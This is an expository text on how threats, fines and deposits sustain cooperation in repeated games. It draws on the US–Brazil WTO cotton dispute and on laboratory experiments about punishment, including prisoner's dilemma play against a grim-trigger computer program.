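In March 2010, Brazil published a list of 102 American goods that would face tariffs of up to 100 percent from 6 April, followed by a preliminary list of patents and other intellectual property, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Brazil's WTO Case Against the U.S. Cotton* (2010). US exporters feared losing sales, and Brazilian manufacturers feared losing supplies. The United States made an offer in early April. Under an agreement signed on 20 April, it would pay $147.3 million a year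 into a fund for Brazil's cotton sector, and Brazil would postpone retaliation. The payment equalled the fixed yearly limit that the arbitrators had set on retaliation over the subsidies to cotton growers.

The United States paid about 18 cents a year for every dollar of trade that Brazil had threatened to restrict. If avoiding retaliation was its only motive, it must have expected retaliation to cost at least that much. Exporters who lose a market can often sell elsewhere, so blocking a dollar of trade usually costs them less than a dollar.

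In game theory, a cheater who is fined normally pays for a past offence and then cooperates. The United States, however, was paying Brazil while many of the disputed subsidies continued. In effect, it was buying time until Congress passed a new farm law.

The United States cut its payment in September 2013 and stopped paying in October, after contributing nearly $496 million. Agri-Pulse's *U.S., Brazil reach agreement ending decade-old cotton dispute* recounts that Brazil renewed its threat to retaliate. But in February 2014, Brazilian ministers recommended asking for another WTO panel to examine the new farm law, which would postpone retaliation.

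The two governments settled on 1 October 2014. Under USTR's *Memorandum of Understanding Related to the Cotton Dispute (WT/DS267)* (2014), the United States agreed to pay $300 million within 21 days and to limit its export guarantees to loans of 18 months or less. Brazil gave up its right to retaliate and promised not to challenge US cotton support programmes until the end of September 2018. The memorandum does not settle whether the United States had ever complied with the rulings.

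Brazil won almost $800 million in payments without carrying out its threat. The United States made its 2010 offer days before the tariffs were due, which suggests that it took the threat seriously. The farm law also suggests pressure, because it removed price and income support for cotton but kept it for other major crops. Schnepf thinks that without the WTO case, cotton would probably have kept its protection against several years of low returns.

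It is less clear that Brazil would have retaliated. When the payments stopped, it delayed, which could mean the threat had been partly a bluff. But Brazil had other reasons to wait, since a new farm law was close and changes to the US guarantee programme had reduced the retaliation it was allowed.

### Retaliation without a ruling

As of 2026, a government that loses a WTO case can keep it from getting as far as Brazil's did by appealing. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States has blocked new appointments. While an appeal is pending, WTO members cannot adopt the ruling, so the timetable that leads to authorised retaliation never starts. Some WTO members, including the European Union, China and Brazil, have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them.

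Governments can still retaliate without permission, and several did so or prepared to after the United States raised its tariffs in 2025. China responded with tariffs, and by April the new rates on both sides exceeded 100 percent. In May, each side cut its rate by 115 percentage points. Canada imposed counter-tariffs in March and lifted many of them in September, although US tariffs on its steel, cars and some other goods remained. The European Union approved counter-tariffs on €93 billion of American goods. It suspended them in August before they took effect, after accepting a US tariff of 15 percent on most of its exports.

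These episodes may show that only a very large economy can credibly threaten a trade war, but other explanations also fit. China controlled supplies of minerals that American manufacturers needed, and Canada and most EU members rely on the United States for defence. We also don't know what tariffs the United States would have set if nobody had retaliated.

### A fine and the threat behind it

*Tariff Retaliation versus Financial Compensation in the Enforcement of International Trade Agreements* (Limão and Saggi, 2008) compares retaliatory tariffs with fines. In its model, fines compensate victims more efficiently than tariffs do, but the violator has to be willing to pay them. If the violator pays only to avoid retaliatory tariffs, a system of fines supports no more cooperation than the tariffs would alone.

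*Renegotiation-Proof Relational Contracts* (Goldlücke and Kranz, 2013) studies this dependence in two-player games. In each period, the players can first pay each other and then choose their actions. A player who deviates owes the other a fine at the start of the next period. If the player pays, cooperation resumes at once. If not, the players use a punishment profile for one period, after which the offender owes a smaller fine and cooperation resumes. Some cartels have used similar schemes, requiring a firm that broke the agreement to buy from a competitor or hand over a valuable customer.

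The prisoner's dilemma shows how large a fine can be. Suppose δ is 0.6, and the players defect forever if the cheater refuses to pay a fine of F. Defecting brings a gain of 1 today, and a fine due next period is worth 0.6F today. The fine therefore deters cheating if

0.6F ≥ 1, or F ≥ 1.67.

When the fine falls due, refusing it would cost the cheater 1 in the current period and in every later one. The cheater pays if

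F ≤ 1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + … = 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5.

Any fine from 1.67 to 2.5 works. For other discount factors, the limits are 1/δ and 1/(1 − δ):

| δ | Smallest fine that deters | Largest fine the cheater will pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2.22 | 1.82 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 1.67 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 5 |

(The limit of 4 calculated earlier for δ = 0.8 applies when the consequences of refusing begin a period later.)

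At δ = 0.5, only a fine of exactly 2 works, and at any lower δ no fine does. Grim trigger also needs δ to be at least 0.5. A cheater who pays the largest acceptable fine is exactly as badly off as one who refuses and faces permanent defection. The fine cannot be a harsher punishment than the threat that enforces it, and permanent defection is already the harshest credible threat in this game.

A fine is less wasteful than punishment without money because the players cooperate in the period after the offence, which keeps their joint payoff at its maximum. At δ = 0.6, a cheater who pays a fine of 2 averages 1.2 from then on, and the victim averages 2.8. One period of penance without money also leaves the cheater with an average of 1.2, but the victim averages only 2.4.

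### Where money reduces the patience required

In other games, payments let players use harsher punishments than they otherwise could. In Abreu's game with low, medium and high output, the best fixed punishment sustains the cartel's profit of 10 per firm only if δ is at least 8/15. Goldlücke and Kranz show that a δ of 1/3 is enough if the firms can pay each other.

At δ = 1/3, the fine is 15. Cheating brings an extra 5 today, and 15 next period is worth exactly 5 today, so the firms are just willing to keep their agreement. A firm that refuses to pay must choose medium output for one period while its rival chooses high output. It loses 4, then pays a reduced fine of 3 before the cartel resumes. From the start of this punishment, its average payoff is

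2/3 × (−4) + 1/3 × 10 − 2/3 × 1/3 × 3 = 0.

The firm could also get 0 by choosing low output, so P = d and it has no reason to resist. Paying the original fine leaves it with an average of 0 too.

The smaller fine brings P to exactly the right level, but a public lottery could do the same without money. At δ = 1/3, the firms would repeat the harsh period with probability 0.2 and otherwise return to low output. Fines therefore require less patience than simple fixed punishments, but here they achieve no more than a well-chosen lottery.

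The punishing firm also has to be willing to choose high output. It earns 5 in that period instead of the 7 it could earn with medium output, but it then receives the fine of 3 and returns to the cartel. Punishing gives it an average of about 7.3, compared with about 4.7 if it refuses and becomes the offender itself.

Goldlücke and Kranz find that two players who can pay each other can always reach the best subgame-perfect payoffs by playing the same actions in every period and using payments to divide the gains. A payment at the start can give one player a larger share without changing either player's later incentives, as long as the payer would rather pay than be punished. Without money, the players might have to vary their actions over time to achieve the same division.

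### Cancelling the punishment after a refusal

A victim who is about to receive a fine does not want to forgive it. Goldlücke and Kranz show that renegotiation does not rule out any of the best payoffs if players can renegotiate only before payments are due. The cheater pays the fine and cooperation resumes, so no other plan could increase the players' total payoff.

But a cheater might refuse to pay the fine and then propose that both players cooperate anyway. If the players can talk at that point, the threat of permanent defection can't enforce the fine, because both would gain by going back to cooperation.

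In the prisoner's dilemma, players can solve this problem by using penance to punish anyone who refuses to pay a fine. Suppose δ = 0.6 and the fine for cheating is 2.5. A player who refuses to pay must cooperate for one period while the victim defects, then pay 0.83 before both return to cooperation. The offender averages 1, the same as from paying the original fine, and cannot gain by defecting during the penance. The victim averages 2.6.

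The victim would reject any credible offer to cooperate immediately, even one that included a later payment. To be credible, the offer must give the offender an average of at least 1.8, because cheating again would bring 3 today and an average of 1 afterwards. Two players who always cooperate share 4, so the victim would get at most 2.2, which is less than the penance provides.

Some games have no harsh profile that works this well, so the players may have to accept milder punishments. Baliga and Evans show that very patient players with enough money can avoid this problem. Such players can achieve any efficient division that gives each more than their minmax payoff, in a strongly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. This holds even in games such as the price-setting duopoly, where no such equilibrium exists without payments.

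Even these players cannot rely on fines alone. Suppose players in the dilemma kept cooperating after every offence and only raised the fine. Either player could then get 3 per period by always defecting and never paying, as long as the other stuck to the plan. To prevent this, the plan would have to give each player at least 3 per period, but mutual cooperation yields only 4 in total. At least one punishment must therefore include inefficient play.

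In Baliga and Evans's solution, the offender endures one period of harmful actions and pays a fine. The players then return to efficient play, but the offender keeps paying the victim in every later period. The later payments matter because a single fine barely changes a very patient player's average payoff. At δ = 0.99, for instance, a fine of 10 lowers the average by only 0.1. A single fine would have to be larger and larger as δ approached 1, and the players could run out of money.

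Baliga and Evans also consider whether offenders might find such a lopsided arrangement unfair and refuse to pay, even if refusing would leave them worse off. They rule this out by assuming that players care only about their own payoffs. A government that must justify its payments to voters may behave differently. In 2011, some members of the US House of Representatives proposed amendments to ban the payments to Brazil, but none became law.

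### Deposits held by someone else

Players can set aside the money for a fine before anyone cheats, so that nobody has to collect it later. Limão and Saggi considered bonds that governments would leave with a third party. A violator would forfeit its bond, so the victim would not need to threaten tariffs. This could particularly help small countries, whose tariffs are a weak threat.

*Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to games with a known last period. After choosing their actions in each period, players can choose to deposit money with a neutral intermediary, who returns it at the end but keeps the deposits of anyone who deviates. The intermediary has to follow a refund rule fixed in advance, and no player receives another's money.

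Take a prisoner's dilemma that lasts three periods, with δ = 0.8. Without deposits, both players defect throughout. Now suppose that each deposits 1 after the first period, and that any defection or failure to deposit leads to mutual defection until the end. Cooperation is an equilibrium because:

- In the last period, a defector gains 1 but forfeits a deposit of 1, so neither player has a reason to defect.
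- In the second period, a defector gains 1 but loses 1 in the next period as well as the deposit, which together are worth 1.6.
- In the first period, a defector gains 1 and avoids making the deposit. Since 1 returned two periods later is worth only 0.64, this saves another 0.36. But the defector loses 1 in each of the remaining periods, worth 1.44 in total, which is more than the combined gain of 1.36.

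The players can reduce the cost by spreading out their deposits. If they pay 0.4 after the first period and 0.6 after the second, the arrangement still deters cheating, and it costs each of them 0.24 in present value instead of 0.36. Earlier proposals, many of them for climate agreements, asked for the whole deposit at the start. As Salizzoni and colleagues point out, this is the most expensive time for players who discount the future.

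Small deposits can add up to a large stake in a longer game. With a discount factor of δ = 0.8, depositing 0.1 in each of 50 periods costs a player at most 0.5 in present value but accumulates 5 by the end. Salizzoni and colleagues prove that patient players in a long enough finite game can sustain any payoffs that give each player more than their worst stage-game equilibrium, even if the deposits earn no interest.

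Deposits still depend on punishment through play. In the three-period example, a player pays the deposit because refusing would lead to mutual defection. The money replaces that threat only in the last period, when there is no later period in which to punish a deviator. Deposits also require an intermediary that the players trust to keep a deviator's money and return everybody else's. Governments would have to give such an institution control over large sums and let it decide who had broken the rules. The United States has blocked appointments even to the WTO's Appellate Body, which held no money and could only issue rulings.

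## Laboratory experiments on how people punish

Laboratory experiments make it easier to learn whether people would carry out a threatened punishment, because researchers can set the payoffs, control what players see and watch the same people play many repeated games. Outside the laboratory, nobody knows, for example, whether Brazil would have imposed its tariffs if the United States had refused to pay. In experiments, the game usually continues after each round with a fixed probability, which serves as the discount factor δ. Participants earn real money and normally meet a new partner in each game.

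### What people plan to do after a defection

Choices reveal only part of a player's strategy. If two players always cooperate, an observer cannot tell whether either would have punished a defection, or for how long. One solution is to ask players for their plans in advance.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019) did this in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Participants first played the dilemma in the ordinary way. They then stated what they would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, and in the last part of the experiment these plans played for them. Asking for plans had little effect on behaviour. Most participants chose one of three strategies: always defect, tit for tat or grim trigger. (For a player who looks back only one round, grim trigger means cooperating only if both players have just cooperated.)

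Romero and Rosokha (2023), in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, also let participants randomise. The 124 participants had passed a quiz on the rules and played games that continued after each round with probability 0.95. They could set any whole-number percentage chance of cooperating for the first round and for each possible outcome of the previous round, which allowed more than 10 billion strategies. About 30 percent still chose one of the same three strategies exactly, and another 25 percent came close.

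Most of the strategies involved some randomness, though less as participants gained experience. The most common random strategies were softer versions of tit for tat. They cooperate after mutual cooperation, defect after mutual defection, and otherwise randomise, cooperating more often if the other player has just cooperated. Players who use them punish a defection only some of the time.

Researchers can also estimate strategies from choices alone, but their estimates depend on which strategies they consider. Romero and Rosokha point to two studies of the same experimental data. One estimated that 55 percent of players used tit for tat, and the other that 90 percent used a random strategy called semi-grim. After one player defects alone, semi-grim is equally likely to cooperate whichever player it was. None of Romero and Rosokha's participants built a semi-grim strategy, yet the second study's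 method ranked it among the most popular in their data too.

### Teams that make up their punishments as they go

Asking people for a complete plan may lead them to make one they would not otherwise have had. Cooper and Kagel (2023) avoided this in *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* by having pairs of teammates choose together and recording their online conversations. The experiment had 58 two-person teams and 104 people who played alone. Mutual cooperation earned 105 points and mutual defection 75, while a lone defector got 175 and the victim 5. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.9, well above the 0.7 needed for grim trigger to sustain cooperation with these payoffs.

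Research assistants read the conversations and identified each team's strategy at the start of every game. Cooper and Kagel compared the results with estimates based only on the same teams' choices:

| Strategy | Conversations, games 1–3 | Conversations, games 5–7 | Choices, games 1–3 | Choices, games 5–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 52% | 32% | 44% | 25% |
| Grim trigger and its variants | 31% | 51% | 3% | 9% |
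| Tit for tat and its variants | 16% | 16% | 54% | 66% |

Some variants of grim trigger forgive the first defection or two. Both methods showed that teams became more cooperative, but they gave different results for how the teams punished. Grim trigger and tit for tat lead to different behavior only when someone tries to restore cooperation after it has broken down. Such attempts were rare, and few teams had discussed them beforehand. Teams typically planned to cooperate for a few rounds and defect if the other team did not respond. When something unexpected happened, they improvised, and the result could look like tit for tat.

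In game theory, a threat is part of a complete plan, which many of these teams did not have. A team that said it would defect after a defection had not necessarily decided whether to keep defecting forever. The conversations therefore show that teams expected to punish, but are less reliable evidence of how long they would have continued.

Distrust was the most common reason for starting with defection. Teams that later switched to cooperation often hoped to lead by example. This was a reasonable gamble because a team that cooperates once against a defector loses 70 points, which it could recover in three rounds of mutual cooperation, at 30 points more per round than mutual defection. Mutual cooperation in the first round of a game rose from 10 to 55 percent among teams, compared with 19 to 37 percent among people playing alone.

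Tit for tat is popular even though a patient player whose opponent also uses it would do better to forgive a defection than to retaliate. People who plan to retaliate may not have realized this, or they may value retaliation for its own sake.

### Punishments scaled to the offence

In the prisoner's dilemma, players can choose how long to punish, but they cannot defect partially. Firms that set prices can respond more gradually. Wright (2013), in *Punishment strategies in repeated games*, studied 100 pairs who played a pricing game over the internet and had a few days to make each decision. The game ended at random. Occasionally, participants stated how their next price would depend on the other player's current price, instead of choosing a price.

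Between 90 and 95 percent of participants initially responded to a price cut less harshly than grim trigger would require, and larger cuts led to harsher responses. Participants who used tit for tat had the highest later earnings, even after Wright accounted for their earlier earnings.

In Abreu's theory, players have no reason to scale a punishment to the offence, because they know the strategies and nobody offends in equilibrium. Wright's participants, however, had to guess how their partners would respond. A harsh reply to a small price cut could start a long price war with someone who was willing to cooperate, while a mild one still allowed cooperation to resume. The sugar refiners showed similar restraint when they matched one another's discounts without abandoning their agreement.

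### A robot that always carries out its threat

People may fail to cooperate because they misunderstand their incentives or because they doubt that the other player will cooperate or punish. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) removed this doubt in *Facing the Grim Truth* by having participants play the prisoner's dilemma against a computer program that they knew used grim trigger. Participants had to pass a quiz on how the program worked, and before every choice the screen showed what the program would do in that round.

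Mutual cooperation paid 75 points and mutual defection 30. A participant who defected against cooperation got 120, and one who cooperated against defection got 15. Grim trigger deters defection if

δ ≥ (120 − 75)/(120 − 30) = 0.5.

A participant who wants to earn as much as possible on average should therefore cooperate throughout if δ is above 0.5, and defect throughout if it is below. The chance that the game continues never changes, so the participant never gains by switching.

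The first two groups faced values of δ from 0.1 to 0.7, and the third from 0.1 to 0.85. Everyone played 24 games:

| | Students, online | Online workers | Students, in a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 100 | 149 | 101 |
| Cooperated in the first round when δ was 0.1 | 10% | 26% | 15% |
| Cooperated in the first round at the highest δ | 76% | 74% | 78% |
| Chose correctly in every round of every game | 2 people | 1 person | 3 people |
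| Cooperated after defecting, in at least one game | 52% | 54% | About 60% |
| Cooperated and later defected, in at least one game | 78% | 69% | 75% |

People clearly responded to the threat, since they cooperated much more when they had more to lose. In ordinary experiments with human opponents, inexperienced players respond far less. Duffy and colleagues calculate from earlier data that cooperation among such players would rise only from about 46 percent at δ = 0.1 to 56 percent at δ = 0.7. Punishment seems to deter people more when they are certain of it.

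But participants did not switch sharply from defection to cooperation at δ = 0.5. At δ = 0.4, about half of them cooperated in the first round although defecting would have earned them more. They lost little by this mistake, since cooperating throughout earned 125 points on average at that δ, and defecting throughout earned 140. However, the size of the loss does not fully explain how often participants made mistakes. A wrong choice in the first round lost them more points at δ = 0.7 than at 0.1, yet they made it more often at 0.7.

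Many participants also misjudged what would happen after they defected. The program never cooperated again after a defection, so cooperating with it from then on earned 15 instead of 30. Participants made this mistake less often with experience, but it did not disappear. Cooperating after a defection might be a sensible peace offering to a human opponent, and some participants may have kept that habit when playing the program.

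A different mistake became more common with experience. Many participants cooperated for several rounds and then defected in what they guessed would be the last. In the laboratory group, one student defected in the sixth round of a game with δ = 0.85. The game happened to end there, so the student earned 45 points more than constant cooperation would have brought. Two games later, the student defected in the sixth round again, but this game lasted 15 rounds and the student got 765 points instead of 1,125. Some of Cooper and Kagel's teams also planned to defect around the tenth round, the average length of their games.

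In theory, grim trigger deters defection equally well in every round because the expected future is always the same. But people who believe that a game is due to end behave as if δ were falling, so a punishment that deterred them at the beginning may not deter them later.

Almost no participants played perfectly, but this is less damaging to the theory than it looks, because perfect play required making every one of 48 or 99 choices correctly. Average earnings are more informative. The online students earned about 84 percent of the difference between the lowest possible total and the total from following the best rule, and the online workers earned 78 percent. Participants who scored higher on a test of careful reasoning earned more.

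### Punishment that does not have to be credible

The robot had no choice about punishing. Bayer tested whether people are more afraid of a human punisher who has a reason to go through with the threat. *On the credibility of punishment in finitely repeated social-dilemma games* describes an experiment with 118 students in Adelaide, who each played five games of six rounds. One group played an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Two others could also choose a third action, punishment:

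| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D | Player 2: Punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | 5, 5 | 0, 8 | −4, −1 |
| **Player 1: D** | 8, 0 | 2, 2 | −4, −1 |
| **Player 1: Punish** | −1, −4 | −1, −4 | −1, −1 or −5, −5 |

The two groups differed only in the payoff from mutual punishment. When this payoff was −1, mutual punishment was an equilibrium of the stage game, because a player who alone stopped punishing would get −4. Players could then credibly threaten to punish each other in the last round, and the threat could sustain cooperation in the first five. A player who defected in the fifth round would gain 3 but then get −1 instead of 2 in the sixth.

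When mutual punishment paid −5, a player always earned more by defecting than by punishing. Nobody who cared only about money would punish in the last round, so cooperation should unravel from the last round backward, as in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

In practice, the two groups behaved alike. Each pair made 12 choices per game and cooperated in an average of 5.5 of them when the threat was credible and 5.8 when it was not, compared with 4.2 in the ordinary dilemma. A player's estimated chance of punishing at least once in a game was 31 percent in the first case and 33 percent in the second. Both groups punished most often in the last round, when punishment could no longer influence anyone. It made up 24 percent of last-round choices when the threat was credible and 17 percent when it was not.

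Bayer concludes that people punish because they resent being treated badly, and that others expect them to. The threat of punishment is then believable, even though it is not subgame perfect. Players were also more likely to punish after being punished themselves than after a defection, which suggests they acted more from anger than from calculation.

Mutual punishment was much harsher in the group where it was not credible, with a payoff of −5 instead of −1, which weakens the comparison. A harsher punishment may deter more people even if they think it less likely, so the two effects could have cancelled out. The last-round behaviour is stronger evidence, because players who punished in that round when doing so could not increase their earnings must have had another motive or been confused.

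Money does not explain most of the punishment in the other group either. In that group, punishing in the last round makes financial sense only for a player who expects to be punished. Bayer's figures imply that about 40 percent of the players who punished in that round faced an opponent who also punished. All the players who punished got −1, but defecting against the same opponents would have earned them about −0.4 or more on average.

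Both kinds of punishment reduced players' earnings. Pairs earned about 39 points per game in the ordinary dilemma and 34 when they could punish. In about 30 percent of the games with punishment, they earned less than they would have by defecting in every round. Players lost more from the punishments and the retaliation that followed than they gained from the extra cooperation.

### Talking before and after someone cheats

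If anger makes threats credible, talking might undermine cooperation by calming people down. Renegotiation theory also predicts that talking undermines cooperation among players who care only about money, since they would agree to cancel a punishment that hurts them both. Cooper and Kühn (2014) tested this in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, in which 346 students played a two-period pricing game.

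In each period, two players chose a low, medium or high price. In the first, they got 60 each if both chose high, but a player who undercut the other with a medium price got 114 and left the victim with −24. In the second, both choosing high, both choosing medium and both choosing low were all equilibria, worth 120, 90 and 30 to each player. Players who chose high prices in both periods therefore got 180 in total. What a cheater got depended on the second period:

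| Prices after one player cheats | Cheater's total | Does the threat deter? |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | 234 | No |
| Both medium | 204 | No |
| Both low | 144 | Yes |

Only the harshest equilibrium deters cheating. If players can talk between the two periods, they should agree on high prices for the second, whatever happened in the first. Nothing would then deter them from cheating in the first period.

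The students played up to 20 games with changing partners. They could not communicate in the first ten, and by the tenth game only 4 percent chose the high price in the first period. Cooper and Kühn then let different groups send different kinds of messages.

Some players could only propose prices from a menu. Cooperation rose at first but soon collapsed, even when a larger menu let players say what they would do after cheating. Players with the larger menu often threatened to punish, but not harshly enough to make cheating unprofitable. By the last game, only 12 percent of them chose the high price in the first period.

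Players who could chat freely before the first period did better. Their cooperation fell for several games but then recovered, and 72 percent chose the high price in the last game. Explicit threats to punish cheating by choosing the low price had the largest effect of any message. Players who received such a threat were 26 percentage points less likely to cheat. Those who sent one were 40 points less likely to cheat, but they may already have been more committed to the plan.

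These results support the theory's account of cooperation, since players kept to an agreement more often when they knew what would happen if they broke it. They also show that people may not find a good punishment on their own. Game theorists usually assume that players know the whole plan, but in this experiment the players had to explain it to each other.

The group that could chat before both periods cooperated most, and its cooperation did not decline, although renegotiation theory predicts that it should have cooperated least. Talking did lead victims to punish less, as the theory predicts. After being cheated, 65 percent of victims who could talk before the second period still chose the high price, compared with 45 percent of those who could not. By the fifteenth and sixteenth games, few players broke an agreement, even though those who did gained 35 points on average.

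Cooper and Kühn think the explanation is what victims said. Victims scolded the cheater in 57 percent of the conversations that followed, and cheaters apologised in 48 percent. Scolding costs the victim nothing, so the players had no reason to cancel it when they renegotiated. The stakes were also small. The 35 points at stake were worth about 27 cents, and many people might give up that much to avoid an unpleasant conversation. A firm that stood to gain millions from cheating would probably care less about being scolded by a rival.

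### Paying to punish strangers

Much of the evidence that people like to punish comes from *public-goods games*. In a typical version, four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to contribute to a common project. Each token contributed pays 0.4 tokens to every player, including the contributor. The contributor loses 0.6 tokens while the group as a whole gains, so players who care only about money contribute nothing.

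In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000), players saw each other's contributions and could then pay to reduce each other's earnings. They punished mostly those who contributed little, and contributions were much higher than without punishment. This happened even when players changed groups every round and were unlikely to benefit from a target's better behaviour. Self-interested players would not have paid to punish in the last round or, by backward induction, in any earlier one.

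Some players may have mistaken the experiment for a long relationship in which punishing others would benefit them later. In *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation*, Fudenberg and Pathak (2010) made this mistake harder to make. They studied 132 people who played ten or twenty rounds in changing groups of four and could pay 1 token to take 3 from someone else. Some learned after each round whether anyone had punished them. The others found out only after ten rounds, so they could not learn from a punishment before then.

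People punished at least as much when their targets did not know about it as when targets found out at once. The share who punished in a given round was about 12 percentage points higher when targets did not know. Contributions were also higher, at 60 to 65 percent of the tokens rather than 35 to 45 percent. The players seem to have expected punishment even though they had not yet learned of any.

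The size of these differences is uncertain because punishment was visible in only two of the six sessions, and contributions were similarly low in one session with hidden punishment. But there was no sign that hiding punishment made people less willing to use it. This is much easier to explain if people punish because they want offenders to suffer than if they punish to change others' behaviour.

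In *Monetary and Nonmonetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism* (2003), Masclet, Noussair, Tucker and Villeval let players punish each other with points that expressed disapproval but had no effect on earnings. At first, these points raised contributions about as much as fines did, but the fines worked better over time. The scolding in Cooper and Kühn's experiment had a more lasting effect, and they suggest this may be because players could write what they liked.

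*Winners Don't Punish* (Dreber, Rand, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2008) added a costly punishment option to a repeated prisoner's dilemma that continued with probability 3/4 after each round. The 104 participants cooperated more with the option than without it, but they did not earn more on average. Those who earned the most rarely punished, and usually responded to defection by defecting. Punishing may not be why the others earned less, since people who happened to meet more defectors had both lower earnings and more reason to punish.

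A preference for punishing can make a threat credible without the rewards, or the threats of punishment for failing to punish, that self-interested players need. Victims whose enjoyment of retaliating outweighs what they lose by it will retaliate without any further incentive. But the same preference can also lead to counter-punishment, as in Bayer's experiment, and people sometimes punish those who haven't cheated. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the public-goods game in 16 cities. In some cities, players often punished people who had contributed more than the punisher, and the option to punish did little to increase cooperation.

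### Whether people punish this way outside the laboratory

Francesco Guala (2012) argued in *Reciprocity: Weak or Strong?* that these experiments show how people can behave in unusual conditions, but not how real societies sustain cooperation. Experimenters give players a cheap, anonymous way to hurt one another and few other ways to respond. Guala reviewed studies by anthropologists and historians and found little evidence that individuals in small societies regularly punish free riders at great personal sacrifice. They more often gossip about offenders, mock them or avoid them. When a community imposes heavier penalties, its members usually act together, which reduces the burden and risk for each of them.

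People rarely have to carry out an effective threat, so an observer sees little punishment. This makes the claim hard to test, because a society in which nobody would punish might look the same as long as people cooperated for other reasons.

Bowles, Boyd, Mathew and Richerson (2012) replied in *The Punishment That Sustains Cooperation Is Often Coordinated and Costly* that punishing is still a burden on the punishers when they act together. Mathew and Boyd had studied the Turkana, herders in Kenya who have no central authority but raid other groups in parties of several hundred. If a warrior deserts or shows cowardice, the community discusses what he did, and men of his own age group may then beat him. Each punisher could avoid the burden by leaving the work to others, so why they take part still needs explaining.

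For *Norm Enforcement in the City* (2012), a field experiment, Balafoutas and Nikiforakis had actors break everyday rules, such as the one against littering, in the main subway station in Athens. Most bystanders did not object, but some did, even though they were unlikely to see the offender again.
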